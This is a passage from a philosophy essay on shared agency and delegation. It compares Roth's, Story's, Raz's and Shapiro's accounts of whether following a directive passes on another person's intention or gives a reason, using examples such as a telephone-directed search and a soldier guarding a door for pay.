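Roth thinks that people normally consider what an instruction is for. A sceptic may object that the driver turns left simply to comply, because he thinks that following the guide's directions will get him to the conference, and that he need not be acting directly on the guide's intention. Roth agrees that this can happen but thinks it takes training, of the sort that elite soldiers get. If the driver thought that downtown was south, and they seem to be heading east, he will ask the guide about it. Someone who only wanted to comply would have less reason to ask, because "turn left" is clear. And if a passenger in the back asked why they were turning, the driver would probably pass the question to the guide.

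The sceptic could also say that the driver is using the guide's reliability as a navigator. Roth replies that this treats the guide as a "reliable black box". A passenger in the back might reasonably think of her that way, because he is not taking part in what she and the driver are doing. For the driver, her reliability is normally something to cite if anyone doubts her directions. Roth allows that the driver could act for both kinds of reason at once.

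When the driver looks past an instruction to its purpose, he shows that he cares about more than obeying it. But he might be worried only about missing the conference, and a wrong road sign would alarm him just as much if he were using a printed list of directions purely as a tool. The driver's question to the guide, "why am I turning left here?", is better evidence for Roth's view because it treats the guide as knowing the reason for something he is doing. Still, a person could ask that question without yet having the reason.

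### What walkers owe each other

If the driver ignores the guide and turns right, the guide can complain in a way that a pedestrian can't. Margaret Gilbert illustrated this feature of joint activity with two people, Jack and Sue, out for a walk. If Jack walks so fast that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to object that they were walking together. A passer-by might also disapprove, but Jack could tell the passer-by to mind their own business. Roth says that Jack and Sue have contralateral commitments, meaning commitments that each owes to the other as a partner in the activity.

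Gilbert thinks that these obligations come from a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness for it. None of them can cancel it alone, and Roth finds this too strict. Guests at a reception wander from one conversation to another without asking permission, and either partner in sex must be free to end it by withdrawing consent. Gilbert allows exceptions where the parties have a special understanding or follow a convention that lets people leave. Roth argues that whatever still makes these activities joint could then be what makes all the others joint too. He suggests that a person might withdraw alone for a good reason, while perhaps owing the others a warning or an apology.

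Bratman denies that sharing an intention requires such obligations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains them, where they exist, by a moral principle that people should meet expectations they have intentionally created in others. He also points out that a pillager and a lazy plunderer can raid a village together, though neither can have an obligation to do his share. Gilbert answers that the obligations she has in mind are not moral ones.

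Roth uses Practical Intimacy to explain where the commitments come from. Suppose someone intends to give Mark ten dollars and tells nobody. If he doesn't do it, he fails to live up to his own decision, but Mark has no special complaint, even if the aim was to do what Mark wanted. Conforming to someone's intention therefore doesn't in itself commit you to them. But suppose Sue decides that she and her new partner, Bob, will go for a walk, and Bob takes up her intention without deciding the matter again for himself. Her authority then commits him to the walk, and he lets her down if he runs off ahead. Sue is committed to Bob because he is entitled to rely on her conclusion that they will walk together, and he does rely on it. She lets him down if she lags so far behind that they can't.

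Roth's account suits delegation because it allows one party to have authority over the other while both have commitments to each other. If Ruth sends Tom to the depot and then has the parcel delivered without telling him, he can complain that she has undermined the decision he was acting on. He could make this complaint even if her intention never depended on his, so the account doesn't need the condition on Bratman's list that was hardest to satisfy in the case of errands.

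### Settling what someone else will do

Roth also wants this kind of authority because of the problem of how Ruth can intend that she and Tom travel to Boston when Tom decides whether he goes. Roth calls this the settling problem. David Velleman's *How To Share An Intention* (1997) gives an influential version of it and proposes that each person intends the activity on condition that the other does. Roth objects that each intention is then conditional on itself, through the other person's, so neither settles whether they will act. For example, if two people each intend to shoot the other on condition that the other intends the same, neither has yet committed to shooting.

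Bratman's answer relies on prediction. People can intend to sunbathe this afternoon without controlling the weather, as long as they can reasonably expect sun. Likewise, Ruth can intend the trip if she can reasonably expect Tom to intend it too. Roth argues that the simple form of this answer defeats itself. Before Ruth can rely on Tom's intention, she has to believe it is well founded. His intention depends on her going too, so she has to predict that she will intend to go. But if she is already sure of that, she has nothing left to decide.

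Bratman's version, in which Ruth relies on Tom's intending the trip if she does, avoids this problem by leaving the decision to her. Roth concedes that he has not refuted it. He still objects that Ruth can never see Tom as settling the matter in the way that she does, because she would then have to treat his intention as well founded and so predict her own. The same is true of Tom, so each would see only themselves as settling the matter in that way, even though their positions are symmetrical. In Bratman's defence, Ruth can still see the trip as coming about partly through Tom's intention, and it is not obvious that sharing an intention requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that predicting an action need not mean regarding it as involuntary.

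Roth also describes a case where a prediction supports an intention but the activity hardly seems shared. Someone wants a friend to join a demonstration but expects that the friend would never get around to it alone. So he suggests lunch nearby and a film a couple of hours later, predicting that they will "come across" the protest in between and that the friend will join in. He can intend that the two of them join the protest, but Roth thinks he is making use of the friend and not yet acting with them. A principal who gives a directive at least tells the delegate what she has decided. If the directive also has the authority that Roth describes, Ruth can intend that Tom fetch her parcel because she is in a position to settle whether he does.

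### Velleman's commanding officer

Velleman considered this kind of solution and rejected it. In a passage that Roth quotes, he grants that a boss or commanding officer can decide what "we" will do, but he puts "we" in quotation marks because he doesn't think deciding for other people is sharing an intention with them. Roth agrees if the subordinate will do whatever the officer says, but he thinks authority can take other forms. Roth doesn't rest his case on consent, because people usually obtain consent through conversation, which is already a joint activity. Consent also doesn't give anyone a share in the other person's reasons. A patient can consent to an operation without taking part in performing it.

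Roth appeals instead to defeasibility and reciprocity. An intention is defeasible if new considerations can overturn it. At the birthday dinner, the friend can revise the plan himself if he learns the restaurant is closed for a private party, or that she ignored his interests when she chose it. Reciprocity means each party can settle things for the other. Once she has chosen the restaurant, he may decide how they will get there, and she will take up his decision.

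A delegate with no authority over the principal can still consider the purpose behind an instruction. If the parcel is damaged, Tom can ask Ruth whether she still wants it, or work out that she wouldn't. To do this, he needs some idea of her purpose or a way to ask her about it. If she has told him only to collect whatever is at counter four, and he can't reach her, he has very little basis for deciding what she would want.

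Defeasibility applies to delegation only in part. The driver can refuse to turn into a closed road, and Tom can go home if he hears that the depot has burned down. But a delegate can usually revise only his own part of the plan, while the friend at the birthday dinner can revise it for both diners. If Tom thinks the parcel is a waste of money, he can say so or refuse to go, but he can't decide for Ruth that she no longer wants it. If she also forbids him to depart from her instructions when circumstances change, he is in much the same position Velleman described.

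Reciprocity, as Roth states it, doesn't hold between a principal and a delegate, because he supposes that neither party has much more authority than the other. A delegate does settle some of the means, and the principal may have to plan around them, as the guide must once the driver has picked a lane. But this doesn't let the delegate decide what the principal will do. Roth earlier argued that some participants in a joint activity can take the lead, and he counted it a strength of his account that it covers unequal cases, so he may not regard the loss of reciprocity as fatal. Without it, though, his account has to rely more on defeasibility and entitlement. Roth says that obeying a command seems to be an example of acting directly on another's intention, and asks how this can be shared agency and not domination. In Tom's case, the answer would have to be that he could understand and endorse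 Ruth's reasons, and that he is free to drop the errand when they no longer hold.

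## A search directed by telephone: does a directive pass on an intention or give a reason?

Story turns Roth's idea of acting directly on another's intention into a theory of directives. He thinks that people normally take up the principal's intention when they follow a directive, even a casual one at home. In his main example, which comes from his own marriage, a wife telephones her husband at home and asks him to find a document. She has a better idea of where it might be, so she tells him to check the filing cabinet. When he finds nothing there, she sends him to look under the bed, and when that fails too, in a drawer of the coffee table, where he finds it. She asks him to scan it and send it to her, which he does after hanging up.

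According to Story, the wife forms an intention that her husband look in the filing cabinet, and she passes it to him by telling him to look there. Most philosophers who have written about directives would say instead that she gives him a reason to look and that he then decides to do so.

### What the husband knows at each step

When the husband opens the filing cabinet, he knows that his wife wants him to find the document and to start looking there. He can guess that she chose the most likely place first, though she may have chosen the nearest. He doesn't know where she will send him next, and she may not know either, since she could be thinking of places as she goes.

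By the time he is under the bed, he can tell that she is working through some sort of list. If the line went dead, he could go on searching, but he would be choosing the places himself. When he finds the document in the drawer, he has done everything she has asked so far. He learns only then that she wanted it found so that he could send her a copy, and he may never learn what the copy is for. Once they hang up, she can't correct him, so if there is writing on the back of the page, he needs some idea of her purpose to decide whether to scan that too.

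Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, describes a way of coordinating called parallel planning. Two people moving a table through a narrow doorway, for example, might each make a single plan that covers both their parts. In the telephone search, only the wife has anything like such a plan. If her husband shares her intention that he look under the bed, he does so without sharing the plan it belongs to.

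### Raz's protected reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known version of the view that directives give reasons. On his view, a directive typically gives a person both a reason to do something and a reason not to act for certain other reasons that bear on it. He calls the first a first-order reason, the second an exclusionary reason, and the combination a protected reason. Moore notes in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz called the exclusionary reason the "central new idea" of his second book.

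Raz's view depends on what he thinks authority is for. Suppose a doctor weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects and tells a patient to take it. The instruction sums up considerations that already applied to the patient. If the patient weighed the side effects against the instruction, he would be counting them twice. Raz thinks authority is normally justified when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by working things out alone, unless it is more important that they decide for themselves. He calls this the service conception. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz says this conception addresses how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's, and he admits that many readers found it implausible.

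On this view, "check the filing cabinet" gives the husband a reason to check it. It also gives him a reason not to act on his own hunch that the document is in the hall cupboard, because his wife has already considered where it is likely to be. The instruction doesn't exclude reasons she hasn't considered, so if he smells burning he may go to the kitchen. Given these reasons, he decides to check the cabinet. When he finds it empty, her next instruction gives him a new protected reason and he decides again.

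On the transmission view, his wife has already made the decision, and after hearing her he intends to look without making one of his own. On both views, his search would look the same to an observer, husband and wife end up intending that he look in the cabinet, and her intention helps to cause his. But on Raz's view he has re-issued her intention, in Roth's sense, so his intention only matches hers.

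Raz's account fits commands better than a wife's request. *How Requests Create Reasons* says that a command, for Raz, summarises reasons the person already has, while a request makes an existing duty more specific. For instance, the husband might already have a general duty to help his wife, and her call would settle what helping her requires this afternoon.

In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), David Enoch gives the example of asking someone to read a mediocre draft of his on a topic that doesn't interest them. They had no reason to read it before, but after the request they do. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving and distinguishes it from two other kinds. In epistemic reason-giving, one person points out a reason that another already had. In triggering, someone changes the facts so that a standing reason comes to apply. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship,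 illustrates triggering with the principle of never spending so much that one can't pay the rent, which applies to a purchase only when certain facts hold.

Enoch explains robust reason-giving by the complex intentions of the person asking and the normative background. In the telephone case, the wife intends her request to give her husband a reason, and it can do so because spouses already have reason to help each other. Lewis (2018), in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, adapts Enoch's theory to explain why such a reason is discretionary. The husband could understand her request and still say that he is busy and will look later.

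### Saving thought and using what someone else knows

Story's first argument for transmission is that directives save deliberation. If the wife advised her husband to try the drawer, he would have to combine her advice with whatever else he knew about where their papers end up. When she tells him to look there, she gives him something to do rather than something to consider. Story argues that a reason alone couldn't have this effect, because reasons don't produce actions on their own. Somebody has to weigh them and then decide, and people often use directives to avoid having to decide.

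Raz can explain much of the saved effort, since the husband no longer has to weigh his hunch about the hall cupboard. Story replies that the exclusion rarely covers everything. If the husband has a pan on the stove, he still has to judge whether it matters more than the document. But the transmission view leaves him a similar task, because transmitted intentions are defeasible for Story, as they are for Roth. An employee delivering a package will stop to help someone in need. If the husband can stay alert to the pan without deliberating, Raz can say that he takes account of it without deliberating too. Story agrees that baseball outfielders who run towards a ball as soon as the batter hits it are responding to reasons, though they have no time to think. A decision to open a drawer could be just as quick, so the saved effort doesn't show that the delegate makes no decision.

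Directives also let people act on what others know. The wife might remember working at the coffee table last week, and she can send her husband to the drawer without explaining this. Story thinks an intention preserves the results of the knowledge behind it, so the husband benefits from what his wife knows when he acts on her intention. But Raz's theory explains this benefit at least as well, and Story grants that Raz is well aware of it. The theory also explains when the husband ought to follow her directions, namely when he is more likely to find the document that way than by searching alone. On the transmission view, he must recognise that she is in a position to settle where he looks, but transmission itself doesn't explain what puts her in that position.

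Story also appeals to the principal's point of view. The wife thinks about where her husband should look, not about how to get him to look there. Story takes this to show that she treats her husband's actions as things she can choose, whereas if she had to persuade him, she would treat them as results to bring about. He considers another explanation, that she is simply confident her husband will do as she asks, just as someone skilled at working a mechanical arm thinks about what to pick up and not about how to make the arm do it. Story answers that a person, unlike the arm, has his own point of view, and that anyone who has to manage him by giving him reasons must keep this in mind. That is plausible for a stranger, but a wife whose husband always agrees to such requests doesn't need to think about whether he will agree, even if he decides afresh each time.

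### Who answers for the act

Story's argument from responsibility looks stronger. A chief executive knows that profits are falling and orders a public relations representative to announce that they are rising. The executive is responsible for the announcement as well as for the order. Story thinks she would be responsible even if she died before the representative spoke, although it would then be odd to say that they were making the announcement together. People who give advice or point out reasons don't normally become responsible in this way for what others do. On the transmission view, the announcement is partly hers because the representative is carrying out her intention.

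A defender of Raz can reply that commanding someone differs from advising them. The executive used her authority to give the representative a reason to lie and to exclude some of his reasons for refusing. That seems enough to make her answerable for the lie, whether or not he made a decision of his own. The same holds for requests. Someone who asks a friend to lie shares the blame even if the friend thought it over first.

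One of Story's own exceptions also helps Raz. Story describes a sadistic drill sergeant who orders a recruit to do something while intending him to fail, and agrees that the sergeant has no intention to pass on. But if the order is to carry a heavy pack across a neighbour's garden, and the recruit unexpectedly manages it and tramples the flowers, the sergeant is surely answerable for the damage, though he never intended the recruit to get across. Principals can therefore be answerable for what their delegates do even when they have passed on no intention.

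Story connects responsibility with an idea of Tyler Burge's about the first person. If I judge that my own speech is going badly and should stop, I immediately have a reason to stop it. Burge denies that my judgment of someone else's speech gives me such a reason, because the speaker sees things from another point of view and I could affect what he does only by "force or persuasion". Story replies with the example of a union president who has told a steward to give a speech in favour of higher wages. When she sees that the speech is turning the audience against the idea, she has reason to stop it at once. She needn't threaten the steward or argue with him, because she can tell him to stop.

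This does seem to show that Burge left something out. But on Raz's view, telling the steward to stop gives him a reason, so the example doesn't show that what Burge left out is transmission.

### Can an intention pass from one mind to another?

The wife can pass on her intention only if she can intend something that only her husband can do, which raises the settling problem again. Story thinks she can, because she can settle the matter by telling him to do it, just as a professor can intend that her students hand in their papers on Monday.

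The husband must also be able to gain an intention without weighing any reasons. Story says that he often seems to do this when his wife picks the path on a walk, but he doesn't rely on that experience because his theory may influence what he notices. He instead imagines that Eumaeus, Odysseus's servant in the *Odyssey*, believes kings can decide what their subjects will do. When Odysseus tells him to bring the bow at a certain time, he does. Eumaeus couldn't sensibly deliberate about whether to bring it, since he thinks Odysseus has already settled the question. Story argues that regarding what one will do as settled amounts to having an intention about it.

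One could object that Eumaeus wants to do whatever the king says and reasons that he should therefore bring the bow. Story accepts that Eumaeus has this desire but denies that he needs the reasoning. The step from regarding the question as settled to having an intention is more doubtful. A smoker who is sure that he will give in tonight regards it as settled that he will smoke, but he needn't intend to. To intend to bring the bow, Eumaeus has to regard the question as settled in the way that someone who has made up his mind does. Raz's defenders dispute that a king's word can bring this about without Eumaeus making a decision of his own.

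Story also explains how an intention could pass between people by ordinary causes. For example, a father decides that his teenage son should be home by midnight and tells him so. The son agrees, and later checks his watch and leaves his date. The father's plan keeps guiding events after he has spoken because his son now has a matching intention and acts on it. By contrast, after Claudius pours poison into King Hamlet's ear, nothing in Claudius's mind guides what the poison does. Going home is still the son's own action, since he could change or abandon the plan if something came up. This account makes transmission less mysterious, but a defender of Raz could accept all of it and add that the son decided to go along with his father.

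### Whether compliance gives up autonomy

If Story is right, the husband acts on someone else's decisions throughout the call. Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that people who can reason about what to do have a duty to act on their own judgment whenever possible. On this view, someone who drives on the right simply because an official says so gives up some autonomy, even if the rule is sensible.

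Story answers that a person can hand over decisions autonomously. If a man freely chose to become a soldier and storms a beach on his commander's orders, he is acting on his own decision in obeying, though not in storming the beach. An earlier choice can't explain every case, since a person who holds a lift door when a stranger tells him to has made none. Story suggests it is enough if the person would have endorsed being disposed to comply in such situations, and he leaves the details for later work. He also doubts that people should always decide for themselves. Couples direct each other all the time, and he thinks this can bring them closer.

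Story does see a danger in too much compliance. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and tends not to form interests of her own. In Story's view, she has become little more than a part of the process by which her husband gets what he wants.

Raz faces the autonomy objection too. As *Challenging Authority* puts it, if people should act on the balance of reasons as they see it, obeying a government that sees it differently appears to mean abandoning reason. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets Wolff's argument against the service conception, on which people may do better by their own reasons if they follow an authority. On either view, the husband could reply that he wants to find the document and his wife knows where to look.

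### A child told to look both ways

The husband could have asked what the document was for and understood the answer, but a small child whose mother tells him to look both ways before crossing the road may not be able to. Story uses such children to argue against Raz, because three-year-olds follow directives every day but may lack the concepts needed to recognise a directive as a reason. Raz's defender could reply that people can respond to reasons without having the concept of a reason, as the outfielders presumably do.

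Story says that the child is looking both ways for his own safety, because his mother saw that as the point of looking. This is in tension with the limit Story adopts from Roth, that people don't act for reasons they couldn't understand. A three-year-old can probably learn that cars hurt people, so perhaps he could understand the reason in the relevant sense. That is much harder to say of an eighteen-month-old.

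Very young children also raise a problem for Bratman's account of acting together. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, notes that several psychologists think that children begin acting jointly around their first birthday and that doing so helps them learn to think about other people's minds. Bratman's conditions require intentions about other people's intentions, so a child who met them would already have much of the understanding that joint action is supposed to help produce. If the psychologists are right, young children must act jointly without meeting Bratman's conditions.

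In Story's solution, which he also published separately as *Joint action without robust theory of mind*, the adult supplies the intention. A father asks his two-year-old, Lizzy, to help him make cookies. He hands her an egg to crack and later asks her to roll the dough into balls. She takes up his intention that they make cookies together, which doesn't require her to think about his mind. Their intention coordinates what they do and even limits their bargaining, as Bratman expects of a shared intention. For example, her father will refuse if Lizzy demands orange juice in the batter, but he might agree to sprinkles.

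He also cites an experiment by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) with children of eighteen and twenty-four months. To get an object out of a cylinder, one person had to push the cylinder up while the other reached in. In two of the four trials, the adult stopped partway and stared at the child for fifteen seconds. Children of both ages often tried to get the adult to start again, which suggests that they wanted the adult to take part. Story thinks they had taken up the adult's intention, but they might equally have formed their own after seeing the game.

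The cookie example also raises a difficulty. Story says that Lizzy's father needn't meet Bratman's demand for interlocking intentions, because he and Lizzy share a single intention, and an intention is fulfilled only if it causes the act itself. But on the two-intention version that Story prefers for directives in general, the father's intention could be fulfilled without Lizzy's intention playing any part, so the two would have to interlock.

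Butterfill describes a simpler kind of joint action that rests on a shared goal instead of a shared intention, where a goal is just an outcome at which people's actions aim. Two men, Amin and Bertram, are getting a barrel into a boat. They share this goal if each is acting to get the barrel in, can identify the other, expects the other to act towards the same outcome, and expects it to come about through both their efforts. None of this requires them to think about intentions, because people can see what an action aims at without thinking about the agent's state of mind.

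Butterfill's account counts some odd cases as joint action. He accepts that two drivers who avoid a collision may be acting jointly, even if one speeds up to make the other brake, but he excludes outright coercion, as when one child threatens another into tidying up the toys. Story's counterexample is a divorced couple who both attend their daughter's chess tournament to support her. Each sees the other there, believes the other hasn't noticed, and sits well out of the way. They meet Butterfill's conditions, but it would be strange to say they are supporting her together. But Butterfill isn't trying to match every intuition, and he offers action with a shared goal as a second kind of joint action alongside Bratman's.

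Carpenter (2009) counts an understanding of others' intentions and of common knowledge among the most basic requirements for joint action, but psychologists disagree about how much small children understand. Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* describes an experiment in which an adult tried to open an empty box. Eighteen-month-olds helped to open it if the adult had seen someone move a toy out of it, but behaved differently if the adult had been away when the toy was moved. Some researchers conclude that the children kept track of what the adult believed, while others think they responded only to facts about the situation.

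Children may not have intentions of the kind that a directive is supposed to pass on, whatever they understand about other people's minds. In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow thinks it plausible that small children pursue goals over short periods but don't plan, and so lack intentions in Bratman's sense. He argues that such agents can still act together, though not in a way that extends over time. Story infers that children take up intentions from their grasp of goals, because he holds that having a goal is the same as having an intention. On the planning theory, that inference fails because a child can have a goal without having a plan. A mother could get her child to look both ways, but the child would have no plan for her intention to become part of.

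Suppose the child turns his head left and right as his mother showed him, then steps off the kerb in front of a bicycle, and she pulls him back. On Story's view, if the child is entitled to her reason, he has failed at what he was doing, because her reason sets the standard for success. On Butterfill's view, he and his mother might share the goal of getting across the road, whatever he thought the looking was for. It seems more natural to say that he did what she told him to do, and that she still has to teach him the reason for it.

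## A guard who works only for the pay: serving a purpose one does not hold

The child at the kerb may have been too young to understand his mother's reason, but an adult can understand a reason and not care about it. Story describes a soldier who obeys his commander only because he wants a paycheck. The commander tells him to guard a door, a task crucial to a larger objective that the soldier doesn't care about. Story thinks the guarding still has the purpose of contributing to that objective, and fails to the extent that it doesn't contribute.

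Suppose engineers behind the door are repairing a radio that the commander needs for a river crossing at dawn. The soldier knows this. He stands at the door until six and keeps everybody out. The crossing might be his own purpose, a purpose of his guarding that he doesn't hold, or the commander's purpose alone.

### What the guarding is for

The crossing is probably not the soldier's own purpose. On the planning theory, someone who intends an end has to look for means to it. If an engineer told him that they had run out of solder, a soldier who intended the crossing would be under pressure to do something about it, even if only to send word to the stores. This soldier is under no such pressure unless fetching solder is part of his job. He does intend to guard the door, and may take some pride in doing it well, but he intends no other part of the commander's plan.

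The stronger case is that the guarding's purpose is the crossing. The soldier's wages explain why he obeys orders, but not why he is at this door rather than in the canteen. To explain that, we have to mention the radio and what the commander wants it for. Story allows that the guarding may also have the purpose of making money, since it comes from a disposition to obey that the soldier has for the sake of money. The same guarding can therefore have two purposes, one from the commander and one from the soldier.

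Story refers here to Matthew Hanser, who argued in 1998 that a commander's purpose belongs to a subordinate's action when it explains, in the right way, why the subordinate did it. The words "in the right way" exclude accidental connections. If the commander was so worried about the crossing that he knocked over a lamp, and the soldier went to the door to escape the smoke, the crossing would help explain why the soldier was standing there, but he wouldn't be there for the sake of the crossing.

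Story's claim about failure is less convincing. Suppose the engineers move the radio to another building at midnight and nobody tells the soldier. He guards an empty room until six, which does nothing for the crossing. Most people would say he guarded the door for nothing, not that he failed at what he was doing. He would have failed if he had fallen asleep. The commander's use of him went wrong, and Story would need a further argument to show that the soldier's action also failed.

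One person's act can also count as another's because of a social role. Kirk Ludwig calls this proxy agency. When a lawyer files bankruptcy papers for a client, for example, the client has filed for bankruptcy, because people recognise the lawyer's role. Similarly, when the soldier turns a visitor away, the army has refused entry. Story thinks directives work differently. On his view, the guarding is attributable to the commander because the soldier is carrying out the commander's intention, and would be even if nobody recognised the soldier as the commander's representative.

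### What Story and Roth would each have to give up

Story adopts Roth's limit on entitlement, which excludes reasons that a person couldn't understand or would not endorse. Yet later in the same chapter, Story says that a commander's reasons help explain the purpose of a soldier's action even if the soldier doesn't endorse them. Roth himself says that a guard who rejects the purpose of the job is only doing his employer's bidding.

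The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because someone can be indifferent to a purpose without rejecting it. If asked about the crossing, Story's soldier might shrug and say it seemed reasonable. Roth's limit concerns what a person would or could endorse, so this soldier might still be entitled to the commander's reasons. But suppose he is relieved by a second soldier who believes the crossing is a crime and guards the door only because he needs the money. By Roth's limit, the second soldier isn't acting for the commander's reasons. Those reasons still explain why he is at the door, as they did for the first soldier, so by Hanser's test the guarding still has the commander's purpose.

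Story could accept both results if he separated three things that he groups under "teleological structure": the reasons for which someone acts, the descriptions under which the action is intentional, and the standards by which it succeeds or fails. He could then say that the second soldier's guarding has the purpose of helping the crossing although the soldier doesn't act for that reason. This is plausible, but Story would lose some of his evidence. Hanser's test would give the same result if the soldier had treated the order as a reason, as Raz supposes, and then decided for himself to obey. That the guarding has the commander's purpose would then not be evidence that an intention had passed from the commander to the soldier.

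If Story instead dropped Roth's limit, he would have to say that the second soldier acts for a reason he finds abhorrent. He would also need another way to avoid saying that Roth's driver turns left in order to torment the guide's former boyfriend.

Roth can keep his limit, but then he has to accept the odd result that only the first soldier is guarding the door for the sake of the crossing, even though both soldiers do the same work under the same order. He could avoid this by allowing an action to have a purpose that doesn't come from any reason its agent is entitled to. But he argued for entitlement partly from standards of success, as in the example of the sofa that had to make way for the fridge. That argument is much weaker if an action can have a purpose, and a matching standard of success, without its agent being entitled to the reason behind it.

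### Shapiro's hired painters

Shapiro is interested in workers like the guard because modern armies and companies are full of them. He thinks Bratman's account leaves out authority and alienation, and that only authority is easy to add. He adds it with the example of the captain, whose crew intend to adopt her orders as sub-plans.

Authority of this kind need not be legitimate. A gang of bank robbers can have a leader in this sense, though nobody has an obligation to help rob a bank. But anyone who intends to defer is inconsistent if they ignore an order without a good reason to reconsider. The soldier at the door may well intend to adopt his commander's orders as sub-plans, and he can do this without intending the crossing.

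Shapiro argues against Bratman on alienation with the example of Abel, who wants his house painted. Abel offers Baker and Charlie a thousand dollars each to do what he tells them, and both accept. He tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that it doesn't matter to him, because he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have picked up a brush, told Abel, or tried to persuade Charlie to stay. Since he does nothing, Shapiro concludes that he never intended it. But Shapiro thinks that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two of them will have intentionally painted the house together.

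In this example, the men's intentions depend on how Abel pays them, not on how they feel about the work. If he had promised the money only for a finished house, they would both have had to intend that the house be finished, even if they hated him. Similarly, if the soldier were due a bonus for a successful crossing, he would have a reason to intend the crossing as a means to the bonus, and he would go and find the solder.

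Bratman claims only sufficient conditions, and one could also doubt Shapiro's description of the case. Baker and Charlie certainly painted the house between them, but it is less clear that they painted it *together* in the sense that interests Bratman, since neither would have minded if the other had gone home. Shapiro relies on readers sharing his judgement that they did. His argument is stronger for large organisations, where the mutual dependence Bratman describes is hardly possible. Most Microsoft employees have never heard of one another, so their intentions can't depend on one another's.

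Shapiro replaces the shared intention with a shared plan. He uses "plan" to mean an abstract specification of who is to do what in which circumstances, not anybody's state of mind. On his account, a group intentionally does something together if it has a shared plan for doing it and each member intentionally follows their own part. The members must also settle their conflicts about the activity peacefully and openly, and all this must be common knowledge. The activity must also take place because of the plan and because the members are following it.

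Shapiro says that a plan is shared if someone designed it, at least in part, so that the members of the group could carry out the joint activity, and if the members accept it. Following the same plan, as men do when they take off their hats in church, isn't enough. The designer can be a single outsider like Abel, or the members can design the plan together or each design their own part. If Abel had given no instructions, Baker might have picked up the scraper, and Charlie might have said that in that case he would paint.

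To accept the plan, Baker must be committed to doing his own part and to letting Charlie do his. He doesn't have to know what Charlie's part is, as long as he could find out if he wanted to. In a large group, it is enough for most members to accept the plan, because a few will always be lazy, rebellious or corrupt. A boss keeps his authority over an employee who doesn't intend to listen to him if most of the others accept a plan that gives the boss that authority.

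Shapiro does not require Baker to intend that the house be painted, or even that his scraping contribute to painting it. Christopher Kutz had already dropped Bratman's first condition, but still required each participant to intend to contribute. Shapiro grants that Baker contributes intentionally, because Baker knows what his scraping is for, even though he does not intend to contribute. In another example, not even the planner intends the result. Shapiro imagines asking his children to pick up their toys, without insisting on it. Each does so to please him, hoping that the other won't and will look worse by comparison. Shapiro thinks that they have cleaned the room together, although he only hoped that they would.

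On this account, Bratman described a special case, in which the participants do most of the planning themselves. They have to intend the result, because otherwise nothing would move them to finish the plan. If somebody else does the planning, the participants only have to follow the plan.

The soldier at the door probably meets Shapiro's conditions. The commander designed a plan for him, the engineers and the troops at the river, and the soldier accepts it. Shapiro might not say that the soldier "works together" with the troops, whom he may never meet, because Shapiro reserves that phrase for people who interact. Shapiro would say that they all participate in the operation, just as the masons who laid a cathedral's first stones participated in the same project as the masons who work on it today.

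But in Shapiro's example, Baker and Charlie, not Abel, paint the house together. Abel intends that the house be painted, and the other two intend to do as he says. The example may show that delegates can act together without having their principal's intention, but it gives us no reason to think they share that intention with him. If the commander had sent one man to guard one door, with no engineers and no river, it isn't clear that there would be a group to share an intention.

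### Acting together with less

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, drops the requirement that participants accept the plan. On this view, people act together if and only if what they do conforms to a common plan and the plan helps to explain why they *jointly* conform to it. Two people who pick up bottles on Malibu beach on the same day by coincidence have the same aim, but they aren't acting together because nothing explains why their efforts go together.

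Salomone-Sehr represents a plan as a triple, P = ⟨A, G, h⟩, where A is a set of actions, G is a set of purposes, and h describes how the actions depend on one another. In the commander's plan, A includes repairing the radio, guarding the door and crossing the river. G includes getting the troops across by dawn, and h makes the crossing wait for the repair. The purpose is a component of the plan, so the soldier need not have it in mind. The crossing is the purpose of the guarding in one fairly clear sense, because the guarding is a step in a plan that has the crossing as its purpose.

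The main example is a ballet company whose dancers are all narcissists. Each would happily dance alone and have the audience's full attention, and each intends only to perform their own steps. An authoritarian choreographer has decided everything. The dancers are obviously performing together, but they don't each intend that the company perform the ballet. Attributing that intention to the company as a whole would be pointless, because it is the choreographer's own.

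Salomone-Sehr sees no reason why participants in a shared activity must be willing, or even aware of what they are doing. In an example of Bratman's, British prisoners of war under threat build a bridge over the River Kwai together with Japanese troops. In another example, a narcissist dances well only when alone, so the choreographer arranges the stage to hide the other dancers from him. Salomone-Sehr is inclined to say that he is still dancing with them, but admits that the case is marginal. Passengers who unthinkingly follow footprint stickers on the floor of a subway station also count as sharing in an activity.

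Like Hanser's test, this account has to exclude flukes. Suppose a mother plans for her son and daughter to do their share of the housework by cleaning their rooms. Before telling them, she mentions the plan to their father. This gives him the idea of making the son clean his room as a punishment, and the daughter copies whatever her brother does. Both children do what their mother planned, and her plan helped to cause this, but they aren't carrying out her plan. To exclude such cases, Salomone-Sehr adds conditions, including that the plan must refer to itself.

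Salomone-Sehr wants a broad concept of acting together, partly because planners care about getting things done, whatever the participants have in mind. Social critics can also use it to describe how a wife who does all the housework may be helping carry out a plan in which her husband has the career. But if a dancer can act together with a group without knowing he is in it, then we can infer very little about what either of two parties intended from the fact that they acted together.

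Asarnow also defends shared agency without shared intention, but his account would not include the soldier. He describes imaginary creatures that have beliefs and desires but make no plans. The simplest have no desires about what others do. More complex ones want the other creature to take part as well. The most complex also want the other to act on its own desires, the two of them to respond to each other, and neither to do anything that conflicts with what the other most wants. They all know this about one another.

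Asarnow thinks that when such creatures do act on their desires, their walk is as much a shared activity as that of two people who meet on Fifth Avenue at 65th Street, chat as they walk to 59th, and part. He considers the objection that such cooperation is precarious because desires can change more easily than intentions. The soldier is almost the opposite of these creatures, since he has a stable intention to do his part but no desire for the undertaking to succeed.

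### The man at the pump

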